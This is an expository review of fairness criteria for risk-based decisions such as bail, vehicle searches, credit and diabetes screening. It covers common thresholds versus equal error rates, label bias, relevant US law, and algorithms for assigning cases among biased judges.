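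Rodolfa and colleagues did not demand demographic parity, either, the criterion that caused the largest losses in Broward County and in the credit study. They suggest two further reasons for their results. First, the models may predict about equally well for each group, so the thresholds do not have to move far. Second, programs with few places select only people with very high scores. Many people just above and just below the cut-off need help, so swapping some of them makes little difference.

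The second explanation is not true in general. Suppose the 2,000 people in the two-group example are applying for help, and risk is the probability that they need it. With 750 places, equalizing the true positive rates reduces precision from 72.2% to 70.9%. With only 100 places, it reduces precision from 95.3% to 92.4%. Precision falls more with fewer places here because group B has many more people at the highest risks than the other group. In Johnson County, Rodolfa and colleagues also varied the number of places, and the adjustment made almost no difference to precision at any number they tried.

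The effect of changing a threshold depends on the true risk of the people whose decisions change. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, prove a version of this for accuracy. When a decision maker relaxes demographic parity, each person whose decision changes adds |2p − 1| to the accuracy regained, where p is that person's true risk. This amount is zero at a risk of 50% and grows as the risk moves away from 50%. If many people are close to the thresholds that achieve exact parity, allowing a small gap recovers a lot of accuracy.

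How far the thresholds have to move also depends on the relationship between group and outcome. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) measures the loss by how closely group and outcome are aligned. If group membership is only weakly related to reoffending, a common threshold already comes close to equal rates.

The theorem of Corbett-Davies and colleagues compares each criterion with the best possible rule, but real decision makers may start from a worse one. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test of whether an existing algorithm could become fairer without becoming less accurate. The test uses one part of the data to look for a better algorithm and another to check that the improvement is real.

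The test showed that an algorithm a hospital used to enroll patients in an intensive care management program could have been much fairer without any loss of accuracy. It could not establish that large gains in accuracy were possible without making the algorithm less fair. After making the improvements in fairness that didn't reduce accuracy, the hospital might face a trade-off between the two.

### Equalizing vehicle searches in Texas

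The Texas state troopers whom Hull discusses were far from the best threshold rule. Feigenberg and Miller (2021), in *Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs?*, studied millions of speeding stops. At the same place and time, troopers were about 160% more likely to search Black drivers than white drivers, and 70% more likely to search Hispanic drivers. Searches of Black and Hispanic drivers were less likely to find contraband.

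The troopers seemed to choose almost at random among the drivers they considered searching. Those who searched twice as often found contraband about twice as often. Feigenberg and Miller found the same pattern when they compared stops of the same driver by different troopers, and stops on either side of the borders between patrol areas.

This means that officers could search fewer Black drivers without giving up their least productive searches first, and search more white drivers without moving on to much safer ones. Feigenberg and Miller estimated what would happen if every trooper searched 1.10% of drivers in each group, which would keep the total number of searches the same and satisfy demographic parity:

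| Drivers | Current search rate | Equalized search rate | Predicted hit rate at current search rates | Predicted hit rate after equalizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.79% | 1.10% | 37.9% | 37.9% |
| Black | 2.22% | 1.10% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| Hispanic | 1.31% | 1.10% | 31.9% | 32.1% |
| All | 1.10% | 1.10% | 35.1% | 35.9% |

The overall hit rate would rise slightly because troopers would shift searches toward white drivers, and searches of white drivers succeed more often. It also rose in three alternative versions of the estimate, but one of the increases was not statistically significant.

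Some people would still be worse off. For every 100,000 white drivers stopped, troopers would carry out 310 more searches, of which about 190 would find nothing. For every 100,000 Black drivers stopped, they would carry out 1,120 fewer searches, sparing about 740 people a search that would have found nothing.

A department could also reduce the disparity by reassigning troopers, without asking them to change how they search. Feigenberg and Miller simulated sending troopers who search often to areas with more white drivers, and those who search rarely to areas with more Black and Hispanic drivers. If the troopers kept their habits, reassigning all of them would reduce the Black-white gap in search rates by about two-thirds and almost eliminate the Hispanic-white gap.

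These results do not show that search rates could be equalized under the best possible rule without lowering the hit rate. The troopers who searched most could have had a hit rate about 20% higher at the average search rate by not searching the kinds of drivers whose searches were least productive. If they learned to rank drivers better, equalizing search rates might then lower the hit rate.

The estimates also assume that troopers would follow the new policy as intended and that drivers would not respond to it. Feigenberg and Miller found little sign of deterrence. When Texas sent many more troopers to the Mexican border in 2014, searches increased sharply, but the hit rate hardly changed. Drivers might still react to larger changes, such as troopers searching only white drivers.

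## Choosing between equal thresholds and equal rates

If behavior is fixed and risk estimates are right, no rule that jails the same number of people prevents more crime than a common threshold. A court might still accept some extra crime for the sake of fairness. Supporters of common thresholds and supporters of equal rates disagree mainly about which people a court should treat alike. Those who favor common thresholds compare people with the same risk, while those who favor equal rates usually compare people who would behave the same way if released.

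### The case for a common threshold

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that decision makers should usually treat similarly risky people similarly. Using different thresholds for different groups violates this principle. In the earlier two-group example, the best thresholds for equal false positive rates were 43% for group A and 57% for group B. A judge using them would jail a man in group A with a 50% risk and release a man in group B with the same risk, and the only reason for the difference would be their group.

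The legal scholar Mayson extends this argument in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019). She writes that anyone who demands equality must say what makes two people alike for the decision at hand. In hiring, two applicants are alike if they are equally skilled, whatever their favorite ice cream flavor. In a risk assessment, only risk is relevant, so a tool that rates one person high-risk and an equally risky person low-risk has failed at its basic task. This is convincing for scores but less so for decisions. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves separate the two, and accept different thresholds where detention harms some people more than others.

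Another argument is that error rates are a poor measure of how a court treats a group, because they depend on the mix of people in it. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who start charging minor drug offenses, mostly against Black people. Suppose a court had been jailing 180 of the 600 Black defendants who would not reoffend, a false positive rate of 30%. The prosecutors then charge 300 more Black people, all of whom the court releases and none of whom reoffend. The rate falls to 180 out of 900, or 20%, although the court treats nobody better and the police have arrested 300 more people.

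Making predictions worse can also lower a group's false positive rate. In Broward County, the model's predictions were slightly better for Black defendants than for white defendants, even though Black defendants had a much higher false positive rate. The AUC, which is the chance that a random reoffender has a higher score than a random non-reoffender, was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel made the predictions for Black defendants worse by averaging the scores of low-risk and high-risk people. When the false positive rates became equal, the Black defendants still in jail were no longer the riskiest ones, and the AUC for Black defendants had dropped to 0.57, where a coin toss would score 0.5.

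A court can equalize false positive rates by knowing less about one group, which weakens the argument of Hardt and his co-authors that their criteria reward better predictions. Equalized odds would rule this out, since a court that knew so little would also miss many more of the group's reoffenders.

Equalizing rates can also hurt both groups. Most victims of violent crime know the offender, so Corbett-Davies and Goel reason that detaining a defendant mostly benefits the defendant's own community, which also bears the harm of the detention. If so, the threshold that is best overall is also best for each community, and raising or lowering it to equalize rates makes that community worse off.

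The point is clearest in medicine, where the same person bears the burdens and gets the benefits of a decision. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) considers screening for diabetes. Here Y = 1 means that a patient has diabetes, and d = 1 means that the patient is offered a test, which is the helpful decision. The test is worth its cost and trouble for patients with a risk of at least 1.5%, which includes 76% of white patients and 93% of Asian patients. To screen 85% of each group, doctors would need thresholds of about 1% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients. White patients with risks between 1% and 1.5% would then take a test that isn't worth it for them, and Asian patients with risks between 1.5% and 2.5% would miss a test that is worthwhile.

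Equalizing error rates has nearly the same effect. With the common threshold, doctors miss 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes. Thresholds of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would bring both figures to 0.7%, but would again give some people in each group the wrong advice. In the 2023 version of their review, Corbett-Davies, Goel and three new coauthors conclude that formal fairness criteria typically lead to policies that are "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning some other policy would be better by every relevant standard.

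Unlike in screening, a defendant whom a judge releases on bail because of a higher group threshold benefits, even if his neighbors are less safe. Equal rates in bail therefore help some people and harm others, and the medical example doesn't show that the harms outweigh the benefits.

### The case for equal rates

Jailing someone for the sake of public safety harms them without preventing any crime if they would not have reoffended. With a common threshold of 50% in the two-group example, 12.5% of the people in group A who would not have reoffended are jailed, compared with 25% of those in group B. Baumann and Heitz (2022), in *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making*, regard the fair distribution of this harm as the main moral issue in bail.

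A defender of equal thresholds can reply that no judge knows which people are harmless, and that each harmless person faced the same standard as everyone else. This answers a complaint against the judge, but it is a weaker answer to a complaint against the policy, because lawmakers can compare how often a rule harms harmless people in each group without identifying them.

Mayson objects, more practically, that equal error rates do not mean equal burdens. If judges mistakenly release half of the would-be reoffenders in each group, the group with more of them will suffer more crime, assuming that most victims belong to the offender's group. Mayson says this extra crime could outweigh what the group gains from fewer wrongful detentions, depending on base rates and error rates.

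Equal rates also appeal to people who think that past injustice created the differences in risk. In Broward County, the police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for a violent offense. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that differences in reoffending are partly a product of past social and economic discrimination, but they point out that this does not make the estimates of current risk inaccurate. Supporters of equal rates can agree and still object that a court using accurate estimates adds to the harm from past injustice. If employers' discrimination has raised a group's risk, a common threshold will send more of its members to jail, and some will lose their jobs as a result.

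Mayson agrees that all prediction, by judges as well as algorithms, projects past inequalities into the future, but she thinks that adjusting error rates only distorts the estimates. She would rather offer people with high scores support, where possible, than restrain them. A group with more high scores would then receive more help. This is a good answer where support works well enough to replace jail, but courts still need a threshold for jail in other cases, so the dispute about that threshold remains.

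Long-term effects can justify separate thresholds for different groups, even for people who usually oppose them. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest that lending standards that differ by group might eventually improve the distribution of wealth. They also cite Hu and Chen's model of the job market, in which separate thresholds encourage members of underrepresented groups to invest in training, until employers no longer need separate thresholds.

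### When people respond to incentives

The bail model treats each person's risk as fixed, whatever rule the court adopts. Jung, Kannan and colleagues drop this assumption in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (2020) and find that equal error rates, rather than equal thresholds, minimize crime.

Their court decides guilt after the event, so Y = 1 means that a person committed a crime and d = 1 means that the court finds them guilty. Let ρ be what a person gains from the crime, κ the cost of being found guilty, and ω the value of the person's lawful alternative, such as a job. A member of group g commits the crime if

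ρ − κ Pr(d = 1 | Y = 1, g) ≥ ω − κ Pr(d = 1 | Y = 0, g).

Writing TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, this becomes

TPR_g − FPR_g ≤ (ρ − ω)/κ.

The left side measures deterrence, or how much committing the crime raises the chance of punishment. Convicting innocent people weakens deterrence, because someone who may be punished anyway has less reason to obey the law. The result follows in four steps:

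1. The groups may differ in ρ, κ and ω, for instance because one has better access to jobs, so their crime rates may differ. In every group, though, stronger deterrence never increases crime.
2. The court therefore minimizes crime by making TPR − FPR as large as possible in each group.
3. The difference is largest when the court convicts whenever the evidence is at least as likely to come from a guilty person as from an innocent one.
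4. If guilty people produce the same distribution of evidence in both groups, and innocent people do too, then the best cut-off for the evidence is the same in both. So are the two error rates, which means that the rule satisfies equalized odds.

Suppose, as in the frisk example, that the evidence follows bell curves centered on 0 for innocent people and 2 for guilty people. Deterrence is greatest with a cut-off of 1, where the court convicts 84% of the guilty and 16% of the innocent in every group. If 10% of one group and 20% of another commit crimes, a person exactly at the cut-off has a 10% probability of guilt in the first group and 20% in the second. A common threshold for the probability of guilt would require less evidence against the second group, so the cut-off for at least one group would differ from 1 and weaken deterrence. Jung and colleagues explain that a group's crime rate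 is informative about guilt, but no individual controls it, so using it to convict people only distorts their incentives.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- **The evidence is equally informative in every group.** If it perfectly identifies guilt in one group but not in another, the best rule makes no errors in the first group and some in the second. Jung and colleagues show that the best rule may then satisfy none of the usual criteria.
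- **People respond to the chance of punishment.** Some may always or never commit crimes, but if nobody responded, the court's rule would have no effect on crime.
- **The court commits to its rule in advance, and people know how likely it is to convict them.**
- **Only the crime rate matters.** The court gives no weight to the harm of punishing innocent people, except through its effect on deterrence.

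The last assumption is the hardest to accept. In the example, 63% of the people convicted in the first group are innocent. If we counted wrongful convictions as a harm, the best cut-off would depend on each group's crime rate and on how strongly the group responds to deterrence, so equal error rates would no longer be best in general.

The theorem does not require police to search every group equally often. In an extension where officers divide their searches between groups to find as many offenders as they can, the court's best rule still equalizes error rates among the people searched.

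This model fits bail poorly. Judges detain defendants who have not yet had the chance to reoffend, so the detention cannot punish a choice to reoffend. Risk scores also rely on facts such as age, which are not evidence of an act. The model better suits trials, or searches of drivers who have already chosen whether to carry contraband. For bail, the main lesson is that the safety argument for a common threshold assumes the threshold does not change behavior.

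### Calibrated scores that hide discrimination

The argument for a common threshold applies to true risk, but judges have only scores. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show how someone could discriminate with a single threshold and a perfectly calibrated score. Suppose a malicious official wants to release every white defendant. He announces a threshold of 30% for everyone and uses prior arrests and other facts to sort Black defendants into three levels of risk. For white defendants, he ignores these facts and assigns each of them the group's average risk.

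To see the effect, suppose that both groups have 1,000 members and the same spread of risk:

| True risk | Defendants in each group | Score if Black | Score if white |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 10% | 20% |
| 20% | 400 | 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 200 | 40% | 20% |

Among defendants with a score of 20%, 20% of each group would reoffend, so the score is calibrated. But the official jails 200 Black defendants and no white ones, even though 200 white defendants are just as dangerous.

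The false positive rates, 15% for Black defendants and zero for white ones, would arouse suspicion, but they would be the same if the court had no information to tell white defendants apart. Scores and outcomes alone aren't enough to tell whether the court lacked that information or had it and didn't use it, so Corbett-Davies and colleagues recommend inspecting the algorithm itself.

Ignoring information moves everyone's risk score toward their group's average. This protects a group whose average is below the threshold and harms one whose average is above it. Banks in the United States used the second effect in redlining, turning away Black applicants with good finances by refusing loans in whole neighborhoods. If Black and white residents of each zip code default equally often, a score based only on zip code could be calibrated and still lead a bank to reject nearly all its Black applicants.

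Broad risk categories can also hide a double standard. Suppose a tool labels red defendants "high risk" at a risk of 30% or more, and blue defendants at 40% or more. If half of the high-risk red defendants have a risk of 30% and half 70%, while half of the high-risk blue defendants have a risk of 40% and half 60%, the average risk is 50% in both groups. A judge who jails everyone with the label and releases everyone else seems to apply one standard, but would jail a red defendant at 30% and release a blue one at 35%.

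The example shows that a calibrated score and a single cut-off do not guarantee equal treatment. It is not an objection to treating equal risks equally, because the official violates that principle. It doesn't refute the utility argument either, because with c at 30%, he would do better to jail the white defendants whose risk is 40%. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found no evidence that any organization had left out information on purpose, but leaving it out through carelessness can have the same result.

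### Scores that ignore sex or race

COMPAS overstates women's risk because it leaves out sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women in Broward County reoffended about as often as men who scored two points lower, across the whole scale. A judge could therefore apply the same risk threshold to everyone by using different score cut-offs, such as jailing men who score at least five and women who score at least seven.

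Corbett-Davies and Goel describe using the same score cut-off for both sexes as taste-based discrimination against women, in Becker's sense. A court that took sex into account could detain fewer people, especially women, without reducing public safety. Some judges reportedly already make a mental discount for women, and Wisconsin uses separate risk assessment tools for men and women.

Adding race did not improve the model that Corbett-Davies and colleagues built for Broward County, but it makes a large difference in predicting diabetes. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a diabetes model on age and body mass index alone. Among patients it assigned a 1% risk, about 0.5% of white patients and 1.6% of Asian patients had the disease. Doctors using this model would fail to screen nearly 14% of Asian patients although the test would be worthwhile for them, and would needlessly screen about 9%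 of white patients.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues do not conclude that doctors must use race. Doing so might reinforce the belief that races are inherently different, and that harm could outweigh the benefit of better screening. But the arguments for a common threshold all support using the more accurate estimate of risk, even when that means taking a person's group into account.

### Arrests as a stand-in for crime

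A more serious problem arises when the data record the wrong outcome. Courts want to know who would commit a crime, but they can usually see only whom the police arrest. Statisticians call the resulting error label bias. If the police arrest a share a of the people in a group who reoffend, and never arrest anyone else, a defendant with true risk p has a recorded risk of a × p. In this invented example, the police are more likely to catch Black offenders:

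| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of arrest after reoffending | 40% | 60% |
| Recorded risk | 12% | 18% |
| True risk at a recorded risk of 15% | 37.5% | 25% |

A judge who jails everyone with a recorded risk of at least 15% releases the white defendant and jails the Black one. She believes she is applying a common threshold, but her decisions match those of a judge who applies thresholds of 37.5% and 25% to true risk.

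The usual checks don't detect this problem, because the score correctly predicts arrests and is therefore calibrated. Adding race to the model doesn't help, because it only improves the prediction of arrests. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues demonstrate this with a model that included race but was trained on doctors' diagnoses instead of blood tests. It underestimated the risk of diabetes in every group, and most severely for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, who may be less likely to have been diagnosed because they have less access to care.

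Equalizing false positive rates does not solve the problem either. People who reoffended without being arrested are recorded as not having reoffended, so the measured rate has the same fault as the score. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it does not use outcomes, but this also means it does not account for real differences in risk.

If the judge knew the chances of arrest, she could restore a common threshold of 30% by using recorded thresholds of 12% and 18%. Mayson objects that the size of the distortion is rarely known. A judge who knows only its direction could still raise the recorded threshold for Black defendants a little. In the example, raising it to any level up to 22.5% would bring the true thresholds closer together, but she could not tell where to stop without knowing the chances of arrest.

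Mayson prefers to change what the tool predicts. She argues that courts should choose an outcome close to the harm they want to prevent, such as violent crime, and make no prediction if the data are too poor. She praises Pennsylvania's sentencing commission for concluding that it could not predict violence accurately enough to give judges the scores. Even arrests for violence may be misleading, for example if white communities are less likely to report domestic violence. But as discussed in the previous section, the racial mix of people arrested for violent crime resembles the mix that victims report. Lenders have less of this problem because a missed payment is the event they want to predict.

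Errors in the inputs are easier to fix than errors in the outcome. Suppose a Black man and a white man have sold drugs equally often, but the Black man has been arrested for it more often. A model that treats every arrest alike will overestimate his risk. If the outcome is measured accurately, a model that includes race can learn to give less weight to drug arrests of Black defendants.

Label bias is the strongest objection to a common threshold. The principle of treating equal risks equally is still sound, but when labels are biased, a single cut-off for the recorded score violates it. The utility argument also fails, because that cut-off leads the court to prevent arrests instead of crimes. Corbett-Davies and Goel call label bias perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning.

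### A procedure for choosing a criterion

Once a court has checked what its score predicts and which information it omits, it still has to decide what to equalize. Baumann and Heitz offer a procedure based on one principle: people who are alike in whatever justifies unequal treatment should expect the same benefit, regardless of their group. They apply it to bail as follows:

1. **Identify the benefit.** Defendants benefit from release.
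2. **Choose the groups to compare.** Here they are Black and white defendants.
3. **Choose the justifier, a fact that makes unequal treatment acceptable.** Baumann and Heitz choose whether a defendant would reoffend.
4. **Decide which values of the justifier matter for fairness.** They are concerned with people who would not reoffend. They do not consider it unfair if judges mistakenly release would-be reoffenders more often in one group.
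5. **Find the matching criterion.** These choices lead to equal false positive rates.
6. **Find the best rule that satisfies the criterion, fully or in part.**

Other choices lead to other criteria:

| What people receive | What justifies differences | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | Nothing | Demographic parity |
| The decision | A few legitimate factors | Conditional statistical parity |
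| The decision | The outcome | Equalized odds |
| The decision | The outcome, but only Y = 0 matters | Equal false positive rates |
| The outcome | The decision | Predictive parity |

For the last step, Baumann and Heitz trained a model on the Broward County data and looked for the thresholds that gave the most accurate decisions, which corresponds to c = 0.5. These are their results on cases that the model had not seen, averaged over ten random splits of the data:

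| | Common threshold | Equal false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for Black defendants | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Threshold for white defendants | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| False positive rate, Black defendants | 35% | 30% |
| False positive rate, white defendants | 21% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 66.8% | 66.2% |

Accuracy hardly falls, though it understates losses. The court equalizes the rates largely by jailing more white defendants who would not have reoffended. A court that found this too harsh could require only that the lower rate be at least some fraction of the higher one. Federal hiring guidelines from 1978 set a similar tolerance: the lowest group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. With the common threshold, the lower false positive rate is three-fifths of the higher one.

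Most of the argument depends on the third step, the choice of justifier. If the court chose risk instead of the eventual outcome, people with the same risk would have to face the same chance of release in every group, and the best rule would be a common threshold. Mayson, like Corbett-Davies and Goel, in effect chooses risk, which a judge can estimate at the hearing. Baumann and Heitz choose the outcome, because it determines whether a detention was deserved. They acknowledge that people may disagree about such choices, and the procedure cannot show who is right.

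Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also ask whether the criterion is an end in itself or a means to better outcomes. People who regard it as an end can accept worse outcomes for its sake, but anyone who regards it as a means has to check that it helps the people it is supposed to help. In diabetes screening, equal rates do not help those people. The case for equal rates is stronger in bail decisions, where innocent people go to jail for the safety of others, but it still depends on how much crime the criterion adds and who the victims are.

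### What people consider fair

There is little survey evidence on which of these choices the public would make. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate the fairness of hypothetical systems for detecting cancer in two racial groups. In a typical question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate, and one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants then rated three systems trained on both groups. The first was 88% accurate for both races, the second was 83% accurate for both, and the third was 88% accurate for Race A and 78% accurate for Race B.

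When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred systems that performed equally well for both races. When the separate models differed in accuracy by ten points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the difference. Its lead over the second system was statistically significant, but its lead over the first was less certain.

Participants' preferences also depended on the apparent reason for the difference. They clearly favored keeping the difference when the group with worse results had more training data, which suggested that its cases were harder to predict. When the group with better results had more data, participants' ratings of the three systems did not differ significantly.

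Tong and colleagues reasonably conclude that people do not always regard parity as fair, but their study offers little evidence about bail. It varied accuracy instead of base rates or thresholds, and nobody in the scenario went to jail. Participants also rated the third system above the first, although the first was better for Race B and no worse for Race A, so they may have been judging how realistic the systems seemed. Most participants considered themselves knowledgeable about machine learning. The survey ran in winter 2023–24, and only 85 of the 194 people who finished it passed the researchers' checks.

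A poll by Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggests the opposite. They asked 144 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity, how a city should distribute free rides to court. People who miss court may go to jail, and the city's Black residents live farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. In the simulation behind the question, the city could get 730 more people to court by giving about 30% of the rides to Black residents, or 710 more by giving them half. Only 19% of respondents chose the most efficient option, and the most popular choice was an equal split. People may be more willing to accept worse overall results for parity when a program hands out help than when it makes predictions, but the two surveys are too small and their questions too different to establish that.

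### US law on group thresholds

In the United States, a court that used race-specific thresholds to release a Black defendant and jail an equally risky white one would probably face strict scrutiny under the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause, according to Corbett-Davies and colleagues. Strict scrutiny is the most demanding standard of judicial review, and it requires the government to show that the racial classification is necessary for a compelling purpose. In their 2018 review, Corbett-Davies and Goel cited race-conscious university admissions as a policy that had met this standard. The Supreme Court ruled against such admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which makes racial thresholds harder to defend.

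Using race within a risk model raises a similar difficulty, even if the aim is to correct biased inputs. By contrast, in *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court approved a sentencing tool that took sex into account, because this made the tool more accurate. The defendant challenged the use of sex only on due process grounds, so the court did not decide whether it violated equal protection.

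The Constitution prohibits discriminatory purpose, so a common threshold does not violate it merely because one group is jailed at a higher rate. Some statutes, mainly in employment and housing, also prohibit disparate impact, but only when it is unjustified. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a well-chosen common threshold for accurately measured risk creates no unjustified disparity. Mayson finds that the law gives no useful guidance on which statistical measure of equality to prefer.

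Executive Order 14281 of April 23, 2025 directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) explains. A year later, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test", its term for disparate impact, from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) gives the effective date as July 21, 2026.

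The bureau argues that the credit statute, unlike the Fair Housing Act, does not permit such tests (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*). NCLC objects that Congress, courts and regulators had consistently accepted them for 50 years. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026).

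The change matters most for credit cards, personal loans and car loans. Disparate impact still applies to mortgages through the Fair Housing Act, and some state laws also recognize it, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). Lenders now have less reason under federal law to check whether a common threshold produces unequal approval rates. The rule does not free them to use group thresholds instead, and Cooley notes that it adds prohibitions and conditions for special-purpose credit programs, which let lenders offer credit to disadvantaged groups on separate terms.

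## Assigning cases among biased decision makers

A court can shift its overall thresholds by choosing which judge hears each case, without asking any judge to decide differently. Valera and colleagues propose assigning cases this way so that the decisions of the whole pool are accurate and satisfy a fairness criterion.

Suppose a court has two judges and two defendants, and c = 0.5. The strict judge jails anyone with a risk of at least 30%, and the lenient judge jails anyone with a risk of at least 70%. The defendants have risks of 60% and 40%, so the strict judge would jail both and the lenient judge would release both.

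| | Defendant at 60% | Defendant at 40% | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge hears the 60% case | Jailed (+0.1) | Released (0) | +0.1 |
| Strict judge hears the 40% case | Released (0) | Jailed (−0.1) | −0.1 |

Random assignment gives an average of 0. The best assignment leads to the same decisions as applying a 50% threshold to everyone, although neither judge uses that threshold.

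### Matching judges to cases

In each round, the court has m cases and a larger pool of judges, each of whom hears at most one case. For every possible pair of judge v and defendant i, the algorithm calculates the value of the decision that the judge would make:

w(v, i) = pᵢ − c if pᵢ ≥ θ(v, zᵢ), and 0 otherwise.

It then chooses the set of pairs with the highest total. This is a maximum weighted bipartite matching problem, which standard methods solve exactly and quickly.

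A judge departs from the best rule only when a defendant's risk lies between c and her threshold for the defendant's group. Even a biased judge therefore decides many cases correctly, and the court can give her those. Take the four invented judges from earlier, with c = 0.25. Ellis has a threshold of 20% for both groups and Ford 40% for both. Grant uses 40% for group A and 20% for group B, and Hale uses 20% and 10%. The court has four cases, one defendant from each group at 15% and one at 30%:

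| Case | Judge | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A, 15% risk | Ellis | Release |
| A, 30% risk | Hale | Detain |
| B, 15% risk | Ford | Release |
| B, 30% risk | Grant | Detain |

All four decisions match the best rule, for a total utility of 0.10. Random assignment of the same judges would average about 0.04.

### Adding a fairness criterion

For demographic parity, the algorithm first calculates how many members of each group the best rule under the criterion would release in that round. The number the judges release from each group must stay within a tolerance α of that number. Suppose the round includes ten members of group B and the best rule would release six. If α is 0.1, the judges must release between five and seven.

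Since someone has to hear every case, releasing at least five of the ten is the same as detaining at most five. Each group therefore has two upper limits, one on releases and one on detentions. Valera and colleagues show that this is a known problem, bounded color matching, in which each possible pair has a color and a matching may include only a limited number of pairs of each color. Here a pair's color stands for the defendant's group and the judge's decision.

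They solve it with an existing approximate algorithm that guarantees at least half of the best possible utility but may exceed the limits. This guarantee is weak because it allows a loss of up to 50%, while demographic parity itself reduced utility by only 9% in the earlier two-group example.

The method also needs a large and varied pool of judges. The theory assumes at least twice as many judges as cases, with enough judges whose thresholds fall on each side of c for each group. If no assignment satisfies the limits, Valera and colleagues suggest adding judges, hearing fewer cases in that round, or assigning its cases at random.

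### Learning the judges' thresholds

If the court knows each defendant's risk, it can learn a judge's thresholds from her decisions, without knowing them in advance or waiting to see who reoffends. Suppose she releases a member of group A at 30% risk and jails another at 55%. Her threshold for the group is then above 30% and no higher than 55%. Further decisions can narrow this range. Its lower limit is the highest risk at which she has released a member of the group, and its upper limit is the lowest risk at which she has jailed one.

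Valera and colleagues start with a beta distribution for each threshold and rescale it to fit the remaining range. An exact Bayesian update would instead cut off the parts outside the range, which gives the same result only if the starting distribution is flat. The court must then use these distributions to assign cases. The obvious method, using a single best guess for each threshold, can fail permanently.

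Suppose c = 0.2, and the court hears one case per round, with a risk anywhere between 20% and 60%. The court knows that Judge Irwin's threshold is 40%. Its best guess for Judge Jones's threshold is 60%, but the actual value is 20%. If that guess were right, Jones would release everyone, so the court never expects to gain by choosing him. If it also settles ties in favor of Irwin, it sends her every case and never discovers that Jones would make the right decision each time. The loss averages 0.05 per round, or 50 over 1,000 rounds.

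Regret is the loss compared with knowing the true thresholds. Valera and colleagues use a similar example to prove that regret from point estimates can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T. The example depends on the tie-breaking rule, since the court loses only when it expects the same decision from both judges. Breaking ties at random would reveal Jones's threshold.

The proposed solution is posterior sampling. In each round, the court draws a random value for each judge's threshold from its current distribution and assigns cases as if the draws were the true thresholds. The court will sometimes draw a low value for Jones and assign him a case, and his decision will narrow the range of possible values for his threshold. As these ranges shrink, the draws approach the true thresholds and the court experiments less.

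The proof treats each complete assignment as one action in a reinforcement learning problem and applies a general theorem about posterior sampling. The theorem implies that expected regret grows no faster than √T, where T is the number of rounds, so quadrupling the number of rounds doubles the bound on total regret and halves the bound on average regret per round.

The theorem gives little indication of how long this takes. The bound also grows with the square root of the number of possible assignments, and there are about 10³⁴ ways to assign 20 cases among 60 judges. For 1,000 rounds, the bound is far larger than any possible loss.

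Relying on best guesses can mean overlooking good decision makers, though. *SMaRT* (2026) simulates the assignment of mediators in Kenya's courts, using data on 30,633 cases and about 2,100 mediators. A greedy rule kept choosing experienced mediators whose performance was already clear, and failed to identify good ones with little experience. Workload rules can reduce this problem. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, point out that if every decision maker must receive a share of the cases, even a greedy rule keeps gathering information about all of them.

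### Experiments with invented judges

Valera and colleagues first tested their method on synthetic data, with 1,000 rounds of 20 decisions, 60 experts and c = 0.5. The average risk was 37.5% in one group and 57% in the other. Many experts had extreme thresholds for the safer group, so they would detain nearly all of its members or almost none, while their thresholds for the riskier group clustered around 50%.

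The algorithm's assignments produced higher utility and a smaller gap between the groups than random assignment, even when the thresholds were unknown at the start. When the thresholds were known, the pool came close to the best rule on both measures.

The second test used the COMPAS data from Broward County. The researchers trained a risk model on a quarter of the data and divided the rest into 197 rounds of 20 cases. The data do not identify the judges, so the researchers simulated 60 judges with thresholds centered on 50%. In one version, no judge was biased. In the other, half the judges had a threshold for Black defendants 1.2 times as high as their threshold for white defendants, for example, 60% instead of 50%.

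With unbiased judges, the algorithm again did better than random assignment, including when the researchers measured utility by who actually reoffended. It narrowed the gap between the groups by releasing fewer white defendants, because releasing more high-risk defendants would have reduced utility more.

The researchers also varied how much the judges' thresholds differed, from a standard deviation of 29 percentage points down to 3. Pools with more varied thresholds could meet the criterion in more rounds, even with half the judges biased. To apply different thresholds to two groups, the court needs strict judges for one and lenient judges for the other. If every judge has a threshold near 50%, the pool applies nearly the same threshold to everyone, however cases are assigned.

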